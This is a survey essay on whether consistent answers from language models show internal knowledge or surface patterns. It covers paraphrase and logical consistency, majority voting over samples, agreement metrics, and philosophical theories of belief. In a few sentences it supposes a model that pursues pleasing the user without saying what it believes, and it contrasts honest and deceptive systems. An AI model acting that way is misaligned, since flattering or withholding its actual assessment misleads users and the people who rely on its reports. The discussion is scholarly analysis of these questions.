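# Self-consistency of language models: evidence of internal knowledge or of surface patterns?

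## What consistency between answers means

A language model is consistent to the extent that its answers to related questions agree. A consistent model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question, and compatible answers to different questions that depend on the same fact. Researchers measure consistency to learn how far people can rely on a model. Some also treat it as evidence about what happens inside the model, which is much harder to justify.

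Suppose a model answers "2,850 km" both to "How long is the Danube?" and, in a separate conversation, to "What is the length of the Danube?" It gives 1,230 km for the Rhine. But when asked "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?", it answers that the Rhine is. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of inconsistency in ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The study asked each model for river lengths, populations, building heights and similar figures, and then had it compare pairs. The rankings implied by the models' own figures were right substantially more often than their direct comparisons.

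The two matching answers show that the change of wording made no difference. The model may have the Danube's length stored somewhere and have retrieved it twice. But its training text probably contained both phrasings close to the right number, so it could instead have learned two separate associations, or "Danube" plus any word about length could be enough to produce 2,850. The contradictory comparison shows that the figure did not determine the model's answer on that occasion. Something else may have, such as which river the question named first. The contradiction doesn't show that the model lacks the figure, since it had just produced it twice.

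A model's answers to different queries can agree because of either a shared internal source or a surface cue. A shared internal source is a single stored or computed state inside the model that causes its answers to several queries. A surface cue is a feature of the prompt, such as wording or the order of options, that predicts an answer without bearing on whether it is true.

### How a model produces an answer

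Language models generate text by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

The model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every question. They hold everything the model retains from training. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Anything it works out during a run exists only in these activations and in the text written so far. The text it receives is the prompt, and the context window is the most text it can take in at once, including its own output.

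Always picking the likeliest token is called greedy decoding. The alternative is to sample, with a setting called temperature that controls how adventurous the sampling is. If the model gives token $v$ the score $z_v$, then at temperature $T$ the chance of picking it is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token nearly every time, and a higher $T$ makes it more likely to pick unlikely ones. Some models don't let users set the temperature. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at temperature zero but had to leave GPT-5.1 at its default because OpenAI's interface doesn't let users change it for that model.

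Many current models also write a reasoning trace before the final answer. The model then predicts the answer from text that includes this trace, so two sampled runs on the same prompt can produce different traces and reach either different answers or the same one.

Separate calls to a model share only its weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer continues a conversation by resending the whole history with every request. Experiments on consistency depend on fresh contexts, which are calls that contain none of the model's earlier answers or reasoning. A model that gives the answer 2,850 km twice in one conversation may simply be copying its earlier answer. When two fresh contexts agree, the model can't have copied, so the agreement has to come from the weights together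 with whatever the two prompts have in common.

### Voting over repeated samples

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a specific technique, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many reasoning traces for one identical prompt, threw the traces away and kept the most frequent final answer:

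$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a).$$

In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 miles. Two sampled reasoning traces used different steps and both reached the correct answer, 25 miles. Taking the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

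The method relies on wrong answers scattering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, points out that a model right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its correct answers coincide and its errors are diverse. The same arithmetic works in reverse. If the right answer takes 30% of the samples and one particular wrong answer takes 50%, a single sample is right three times in ten and a large vote almost never is. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this on GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions: for small models from the Qwen and Llama families, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems. On easier material, strong models leave voting little to do. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, took Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on the MATH-500 problem set with 15 samples, at roughly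 fifteen times the cost. (A second model picked the most consistent answer there, in place of a strict count.)

This does not resolve the Danube contradiction. The model could give the same answer to each question a hundred times, and its answers to the different questions could still contradict each other. Wang and colleagues noted that their notion of consistency differed from the one in earlier work on factual knowledge. Below, "voting" means their technique and "consistency" means agreement across related queries.

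### Kinds of consistency

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for consistency. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Here, consistency is used broadly to mean agreement between answers to queries whose answers ought to be related, whether or not the answers are true. Types of consistency differ in how the queries are related.

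| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Send "How long is the Danube?" ten times and compare the answers. |
| Paraphrase | "How long is the Danube?" and "What is the length of the Danube?" |
| Logical relation | "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" |
| Definition against use | Define "tributary", then judge whether the Inn is a tributary of the Danube. |
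| Language | "How long is the Danube?" and "Wie lang ist die Donau?" |
| Added context | The same question, with and without "My friend thinks it's about 1,900 km." |

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) formally define consistency under paraphrase in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. They write $p \sim q$ when two texts have the same meaning, and $g(p)$ for the model's greedy answer to $p$. A model is self-consistent if $p \sim q$ always implies $g(p) \sim g(q)$. Translation fits the same formula. Logical relations generally don't, because consistent answers may be opposites, as with the two river comparisons, so the experimenter has to supply the rule that connects them. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a simple error that breaks such a rule. When asked how A relates to B, a model works out how B relates to A and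 then reports that relation without reversing it.

One question can also contain another. In Chen and colleagues' example, the running time a model gives for the best movie of 2022 should match the running time of whichever film it names as the best of 2022. Madhwal and colleagues ran a current version of this test on models including the frontier models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5. They compared each model's direct answers to multi-step questions with the answers it reached by taking one sub-question at a time, in separate calls. Consistency rose with model size, but even among the most accurate models it reached only 59.7% on MuSiQue, one of the harder question sets.

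Consistency between definition and use means that a model applies a concept in line with its own definition of it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model produces an example of a concept, and a second prompt asks whether that text is an invalid example of it. If the model answers "yes", it has rejected its own example.

Repeated sampling differs from the other tests because the query never changes, so all the variation comes from the sampling. At temperature zero, the answers should match more or less by construction. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling at high temperature produces tokens the model would normally avoid and can make it look less consistent than it is. Studies of paraphrase therefore tend to use greedy decoding, so that any difference comes from the wording. Where the interface doesn't allow greedy decoding, a difference between two wordings may be partly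 sampling noise, and sending each wording several times would help control for this.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure for a paraphrase set, meaning several wordings of one question that someone has checked for sameness of meaning, is the share of pairs that agree. With $n$ wordings there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of answers. If answer $a$ turns up $n_a$ times, the pairwise agreement rate is

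$$A = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If three of five wordings get the answer 2,850 km and two get 2,780 km, the first group contains three agreeing pairs and the second contains one. The agreement rate is therefore 4 out of 10 pairs, or 0.4. This is lower than the majority's share of 60% because each minority answer disagrees with several others. Even one differing answer among five lowers the rate to 0.6.

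Whether 0.4 is a high score depends on how many answers were possible. On a yes/no question, 0.4 is the lowest score five answers can get, and answering by coin toss would average 0.5. On an open question about the length of a river, 0.4 is far above chance. Researchers also need a way to decide which free-text answers count as the same, and they often use another model for this. Madhwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

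Nothing in the formula refers to the truth. Imagine a test of ten yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no", each in five wordings:

| Behaviour | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" to everything | 1.0 | 50% |
| Right on every wording of eight questions, wrong on every wording of two | 1.0 | 80% |
| Right on four of the five wordings of every question | 0.6 | 80% |
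| Tosses a coin | about 0.5 | about 50% |

The model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent, though its answers reflect no knowledge of the subject. The model in the third row is much less consistent but much more accurate. Average accuracy can't distinguish the two 80% models, and this limitation matters in practice. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording typically moved average accuracy by five points or less, while up to 23% of individual questions switched between right and wrong.

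When a question has only one right answer, a model that answers every wording correctly must be consistent, but a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong. The kind of consistency tested also matters. A model that always says "yes" will always pass a paraphrase test, but it will contradict itself when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and then whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube.

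Language models can agree strongly with themselves on wrong answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the cases where a model's greedy answer and all 15 further samples gave the same wrong answer. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while unanimous errors held steady or rose slightly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs with 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA Diamond results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less but was slightly more accurate. A small check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, showed a similar pattern. Agreement still correlated with correctness in every condition Ding examined, at 0.20 to 0.59, so it seems to be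 what *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calls "graded evidence of correctness, not certification".

A reasoning model errs less often, but when it does err, its samples are more likely to agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, applied the pairwise formula to wrong answers only, using two Qwen3 models that can run with or without a reasoning trace on identical weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.38 without a trace to 0.51 with one, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Part of the rise may have been a selection effect, since the reasoning runs get fewer and presumably harder problems wrong, but it remained when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong repeatedly.

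### The first large test

The question in its current form comes from a debate around 2019 and 2020 about whether pretrained language models could serve as knowledge bases, meaning stores of facts that people query in plain language. A proper knowledge base returns the same fact however the user phrases the query. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models at the time did this.

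Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models of an older type that fills in a blank. Given "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", a consistent model puts the same network in both. They let the models choose only among plausible answers for each relation, which made the task easier, and scored the share of paired sentences that got the same answer.

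The best model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. It was right 48.1% of the time on the standard wording, and right on every wording for 29.5% of the facts. Three wordings of a question about who makes iCloud produced the answers Microsoft, Google and Sony. Three wordings of the same question about Yahoo! Messenger all produced Microsoft, which is consistent but wrong, even though the question contains the right answer. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the test to 45 more languages and reported that consistency was much worse outside English.

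Elazar and colleagues also looked at BERT's activations at the blank. These grouped mainly by sentence pattern and much less by the subject of the sentence, which one would not expect of a model that looks up an entry for each subject. They also trained a smaller BERT model for consistency by penalising it whenever two wordings led to different predictions. Combined with ordinary language training, this raised consistency on new relations from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy by about two points. Without the ordinary training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

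## What would count as one belief behind many answers

When Elazar and colleagues trained a BERT model only to agree with itself, it became more consistent but lost most of its accuracy. Few people would say that the added consistency gave the model firmer beliefs, but explaining why not requires a view of what a belief is. Philosophers disagree about whether having a belief just means behaving consistently, or whether consistent behaviour is only a symptom of having one.

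### Three accounts of belief

Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways an observer can interpret as rational. On Dennett's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *AI Wellbeing*, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, whatever goes on inside it. On this view, if a model's stated lengths, its comparisons of rivers and its advice on boat trips all fit a Danube of 2,850 km, then it believes the Danube is that long, and there is no further fact about what it believes to discover. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this kind of theory to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*.

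On this account, a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behavior by assuming that it believes roughly what it ought to, given its information, and acts accordingly. This requires some consistency. The computer scientist Wilder, in a blog post on the psychology of language models, describes an agent whose response to one situation doesn't help you predict its response to the next. Nobody could usefully describe that agent as having beliefs. A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly predictable, but it doesn't have beliefs either, because predicting its answers doesn't require any assumption about what it believes.

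The usual complaint is that this theory attributes beliefs too readily. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that it ascribes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, partly agree and emphasise that the theory allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, without requiring consciousness or intelligence. Dennett does exclude thermometers, because he thinks talk of beliefs has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

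Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions. Robert Stalnaker's formula is that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were true, along with your other beliefs. Some dispositionalists add cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to draw the obvious conclusion. Eric Schwitzgebel adds conscious ones too, and treats a being with only part of the usual pattern as a borderline case. This suits the model in the Danube example rather well. It is disposed to give the figure when asked and isn't disposed to rank rivers by it, so a dispositionalist can say that it partly believes the figure and leave it there. (Without conscious experience, a model could never be more than borderline on Schwitzgebel's view.)

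For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right causal role in the system. Behaviour is only evidence of that state. Answers can agree without such a state, or conflict despite one because something else may intervene before the output. The idea of a shared internal source is closest to this account but less demanding, since one state could cause several answers without meeting anyone's standard for belief.

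In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. They are much less sure that these states guide behaviour steadily enough to be beliefs, and they think that instability when prompts change slightly may be the most serious threat to the idea. This instability threatens both interpretationist and representationalist accounts, but they expect representationalists to settle the question more easily because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

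### A lookup table and a divided mind

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine about which these accounts imply different answers. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing and stored them all in a computer. When someone types a remark, the computer finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed and printed so far and prints the next line of that one, until the hour is up. Block thought the machine was about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

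Block's machine would pass any consistency test that fits into the hour of conversation it was built for. If it were asked for the length of the Danube in fifty wordings, and then whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, all its answers would agree because the programmers made sure of it. But each wording leads to a separate entry in the machine, and someone could change one entry without affecting the other forty-nine. The common cause of the answers is the programmers' knowledge, which is outside the machine. Similarly, one might suspect that any agreement between a language model's answers comes from the people who wrote its training text.

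An interpretationist who thinks that being interpretable is enough for belief has to accept that the machine has beliefs. One who doesn't can add a background condition, such as that the replies mustn't come from a list, but this concedes that belief depends partly on how the machine works inside. Dispositionalists can point out that the machine never infers anything and so lacks the cognitive dispositions. That works less well for Stalnaker, who identifies the mental states involved by their role in explaining behaviour. Representationalists can easily deny that the machine has a belief about the Danube's length, because it has a huge number of entries that mention the length but no single state that functions as a belief about it.

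A common reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. A hundred words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 make $10^{400}$ strings. Even if only one in $10^{200}$ were sensible, $10^{200}$ would remain, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But size does matter for real models, because a model with limited weights can't have a separate entry for every possible question. Wide agreement on questions that nobody wrote down is therefore some reason to think the model is doing more than looking up replies, though it could still be using a modest number of shortcuts that each cover many questions.

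The opposite difficulty is that people plainly have beliefs that don't fit together. David Lewis gave an example from his own life in 1982. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never used all three beliefs at once. He used different fragments of his beliefs in different situations, and each fragment was consistent. Stalnaker defended a similar picture in *Inquiry* (1984), and Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can even help a creature that forms beliefs unreliably, since a mistake in one fragment doesn't spread to the rest.

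Fragmentation lets an interpreter keep ascribing beliefs to the model that gets the Danube's length right and the comparison wrong. Questions about length call up one fragment, and comparisons call up another. But the interpreter could explain away any contradiction by adding a fragment, and a system with a separate fragment for every question is no different from Block's machine. To avoid this, the interpreter has to say, before seeing the answer, which fragment a question will call up. Fragmentation also suggests looking for a fragment that serves many questions rather than for freedom from contradiction. One belief behind many answers requires such a fragment, but a model can have one and still be quite inconsistent elsewhere.

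### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take the representationalist route and describe what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. One reason for looking inside is that the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't carry over to models. You can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true and see which bet they take. A model can't collect the dollar, and we have no reason to suppose it would want it. Herrmann and Levinstein look instead for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses that mark, with other information, to produce its output. They propose four standards for such a representation, all matters of degree.

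Accuracy requires that what the representation marks as true should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, so a representation that was usually wrong and made no difference to performance wouldn't count as a belief. But the only usable test sentences are about settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein had run into this problem before. Other researchers had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", which showed that the probes had picked up something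 other than truth.

Coherence is the standard closest to consistency. It requires a representation to rate paraphrases the same way, follow logic or the laws of probability, and extend to compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Its advantage is that an experimenter can test it without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. However, many representations that are not beliefs are also coherent. A model's representation of what would be true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo would rate paraphrases the same way and reverse its rating under negation, but it would not be the model's view of the actual world.

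This standard applies to the model's internal representation. Consistent answers are at best indirect evidence that a representation meets it, because they also depend on all the processing between the representation and the output.

Uniformity means that the model encodes truth in the same way for different subjects, such as the positions of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. Without it, researchers couldn't use a method that works on geography to read the model's view on a topic where they don't know the answer. They also report some weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that truth seemed to lie along different directions in a model's activations for affirmative and negated sentences about cities. A model like that may still track the truth piecemeal, but not through a single representation.

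The last standard, use, is that the model should rely on the representation the way a system relies on beliefs. The test is to alter the representation and observe the output. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. When the experimenter pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model recommends a newspaper instead.

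Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient. They say less against uniformity and use, but these aren't sufficient either. A representation of whether a sentence is grammatical could be uniform across every subject without being a belief. A model could also rely heavily on a representation of what the user wants to hear, and altering it would change the answers. Telling whether a model relies on a representation as it would on a belief takes some understanding of its overall procedure, which nobody has. An honest system and a deceptive one, for example, would both do better with more true beliefs but would use them to write very different things. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that possibly no representation in a language model meets all four standards, in which case they think talk of its beliefs wouldn't be much help.

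### Whether a model ought to be coherent

All this takes for granted that coherence is a reasonable thing to expect. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves the goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track the truth anyway, at least some of the time. (Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says the aim was to urge caution about words like "belief", and that the need for caution lessens as developers add capabilities such as vision.)

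Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) make a more careful version of the sceptical argument in *Are Language Models Rational?* and then limit its scope. They distinguish the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply.

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of them are beliefs. A false belief is defective, but imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective just because you aren't one. So what makes a state a belief is partly what it is supposed to achieve. In a model that has only had its initial training on text, the internal states are supposed to help predict text, so a simplified and false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better than a true one. They conclude that these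 states aren't beliefs and that there is no reason to demand coherence of them. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the training text contradicts itself constantly, and a good model of it should reflect that.

Fine-tuning that rewards a model for being truthful can make truth part of the purpose of its internal states. Two contradictory beliefs then can't both succeed, because they can't both be true. Perception could have the same effect, as could training on text that developers select for being true.

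The same reasoning extends to degrees of belief, through a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose a model gives "the Danube is longer than the Rhine" a degree of belief of 0.7 and gives its negation 0.6. These should add up to one and don't. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances from the truth, so lower is better:

| Degrees of belief | Score if the Danube is longer | Score if it isn't |
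|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair in the lower row is closer to the truth whichever river is longer. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. Anything that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

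If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the models that Elazar and colleagues tested weren't irrational when they contradicted themselves, because they had only learned to fill in blanks. The assistants people use today have all been fine-tuned, so this exemption covers few of them. But it is unclear how far fine-tuning aims at truth, since human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge.

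Their view also has the odd consequence that two models could have identical weights but only one of them have beliefs, because one developer selected the training text for its truth and the other used text that merely happened to be true. This may be acceptable in a theory of norms, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the models will answer.

When a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, it may be failing to meet the demand for coherence, or it may be accurately modelling contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that nobody can separate these explanations in existing models, because nobody knows how incoherent their training text is. In related work, they trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text with a controlled amount of incoherence, and its probabilities appeared to track that amount.

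### Inconsistency as pooled judgement

A model can learn to contradict itself even from writers who are each consistent. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest that a model's confidence in a sentence follows how often its training text presents that sentence as true, with each sentence treated separately. This amounts to the writers voting on one sentence at a time, and voting theorists have long known that such votes can produce results that contradict each other.

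Suppose three guidebook authors write about a river. Let $p$ be "boats can use the river all year" and $q$ be "the water is clean enough for swimming".

| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Authors can each be consistent while their majority views contradict one another. For example, one majority may say that boats can use a river all year, another that people can swim in it, and a third that the two claims are not both true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A model that gave the majority answer on each claim would produce a set of views that no author holds, and looking for one belief behind them would be a mistake.

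The contradiction appears only when the votes become yes-or-no answers. As proportions, the votes are two thirds, two thirds and one third, which are coherent probabilities because they follow from giving each author a one-third chance of being right. Averaging the answers of any number of authors also gives coherent probabilities, as long as each author is consistent and has an opinion on every question. Inconsistent answers therefore don't by themselves show that a model's underlying degrees of belief are inconsistent, since a model with coherent degrees of belief could contradict itself by answering each question with whichever reply is more likely.

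To test the hypothesis, Betz and Richardson simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, which one can think of as tennis players in order of height. These simulated authors wrote short texts in an artificial language that could express only that one player was taller or shorter than another. Betz and Richardson trained a new T5 model, an older type of language model, on each of 120 such collections of texts. To measure a model's degree of belief, they hid the relation in a sentence and took the probability the model gave to "taller".

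Where more than two thirds of the authors had a view they could express, the model's degrees of belief typically came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the authors' vote. Where few or none did, the match was much worse. Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints that a ranking has to satisfy (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C). Models tended to have more violations when their authors' pooled votes did too, with a correlation of 0.54. This is decent support for Betz and Richardson's explanation, though they consider it strong, and a correlation of that size leaves roughly 70% of the variation between models unexplained. Their measure is also stricter than probability theory, because they count a violation when three statements that can't all be true each get two thirds of the vote, although those degrees of belief are coherent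 as probabilities.

They then had each model write short texts starting from statements it was confident in and trained it on the results. In one group of models, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original authors' texts brought no comparable improvement. Writing out what follows from its beliefs seems to have led a model to sentences it had given a low probability, and it seems to have revised its beliefs when trained on them. A follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), calls models trained in this way epistemic agents but denies that the pre-trained models of the time were.

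Betz and Richardson acknowledge that it is an open question whether pooling explains the contradictions of large models trained on ordinary language. They mention that XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Pooling texts by authors who disagree could produce a cycle like this, but disagreement about where these cities lie doesn't seem the most likely cause.

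Pooling can also produce agreement. If nearly all sources give the Danube the same length, a vote taken separately for each sentence will return that length for every wording and get the comparisons right as well. The model would appear to have one belief behind its answers, even though each answer separately reflected a consensus in its training text.

### What would hold the belief

When people ask what a model believes, it is unclear what "the model" refers to. It could be the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein compare weights to a person's standing beliefs, such as your belief about your birthday while you are thinking about something else, and activations to the beliefs a person has in mind at a given moment. But the weights produce an answer only when given a prompt, and different prompts can lead to very different behaviour.

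Another candidate is the single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that what people talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and not as the abstract model or the hardware. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a similar idea as a possible answer to the problem of instability. If a model writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, there are two agents with different goals, and it shouldn't be surprising that they differ. (Their other suggestion is that there is one agent with a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and that it doesn't always say what it believes.)

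The belief could also belong to a persona, a character that the model adopts. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider the strongest candidates for a mind to be the instance running in one conversation, a persona within such an instance, and a persona of the model more generally. In favour of the instance they cite attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones and so gives a conversation something like psychological continuity. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates the mind further from the weights, in a character that emerges within the conversation and that a user can sustain across several different models.

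The choice changes what a contradiction means.

| Holder | Two fresh contexts contradict each other | One conversation contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer is inconsistent | One believer is inconsistent |
| A conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer is inconsistent |
| A persona | Depends on whether both contexts brought out the same persona | One believer is inconsistent, unless the persona changed |

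If each conversation is a separate believer, as on Chalmers's view, then matching answers from two fresh contexts can't express one belief, any more than matching answers from two people who went to the same school can. Most consistency experiments use fresh contexts, so on this view they compare different believers. But both conversations run on the same weights, so whoever holds the belief, we can still ask whether one stored state in those weights produced both answers.

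Some systems have an obvious place to look for a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that combine a language model with a file of memories in plain English. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent's belief consists of having the corresponding sentence in its memory file, and similarly for desires. An experimenter could delete the line about the party and see which behaviour stopped. In a language model without a file, nobody knows in advance where the equivalent of that line would be, or whether there is one.

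### How large a core of consistency has to be

Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss a model's beliefs without first settling whether they are real. A system quasi-believes something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. This is the interpretationist definition of belief, without the claim that it captures genuine belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that Chalmers readily admits the definition is a stipulation. If a model opens the right file because it quasi-believes the file is in a certain folder, it will behave the same way whether or not philosophers decide that quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs.

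Chalmers thinks a model can have quasi-beliefs despite some instability. Interpretation needs only a core of consistency to get started, though a model may be too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there. Chalmers judges that current models have enough of this core to support quite a lot of quasi-beliefs.

The weakness is that the interpreter chooses which answers form the core. Suppose a model states the lengths of 50 rivers and also compares them in pairs, and the stated lengths imply one ranking while most of the 1,225 comparisons fit another. Either ranking gives the interpreter a consistent core. One interpreter starts from the lengths, concludes that the model quasi-believes the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and dismisses the conflicting comparisons as slips. Another starts from the far more numerous comparisons and concludes that the model quasi-believes the Rhine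 is longer and merely recites the lengths.

Wilder points out that any behaviour is compatible with sufficiently bizarre beliefs, so an interpreter needs some standard of what a rational agent would believe. That standard doesn't settle the river case, because both readings describe a rational agent. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. This would favour the stated lengths if they were more accurate than the comparisons, as Lehmann and colleagues found. But if the model used its comparisons to choose the longer river for a trip, Stalnaker's definition would favour the comparisons, because the model acts on them.

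The interpreter can reduce this freedom by choosing the core before seeing the rest of the answers, then checking how well it predicts them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) turns this check into a statistical test of whether a single unobserved degree of belief can account for many different answers.

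## The argument from consistent answers to a shared internal source

Even if one degree of belief predicted all of a model's answers, that wouldn't show what inside the model produces them. People who think that consistent answers come from a single place usually rely, more or less explicitly, on this argument:

1. The model's answers to two queries that depend on the same fact agree.
2. If one internal source produced both answers, they would probably agree.
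3. If no single source produced both, they probably wouldn't agree.
4. So one internal source probably produced both.

The conclusion is only probable, and how probable depends partly on how plausible a shared source was before anyone saw the answers. Anyone can check whether the answers agree, and a single source would probably make them agree, although a model could have a source and fail to use it. Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because answers can agree for several other reasons.

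### Other explanations for agreement

The model may have learned each answer separately. If its training text mostly gives the right length for the Danube, the answers would still match, but their common cause would be outside the model, as it was with Block's conversation machine.

A surface cue could also produce consistent answers. Suppose an experimenter asks a multiple-choice question in two languages, and the right option is the longest one in both. A model that favours long options will give matching answers without knowing the fact being tested. Whatever detects long options is technically also a state inside the model that causes both answers, so the argument is only interesting if it shows that the shared source carries information about the fact in question.

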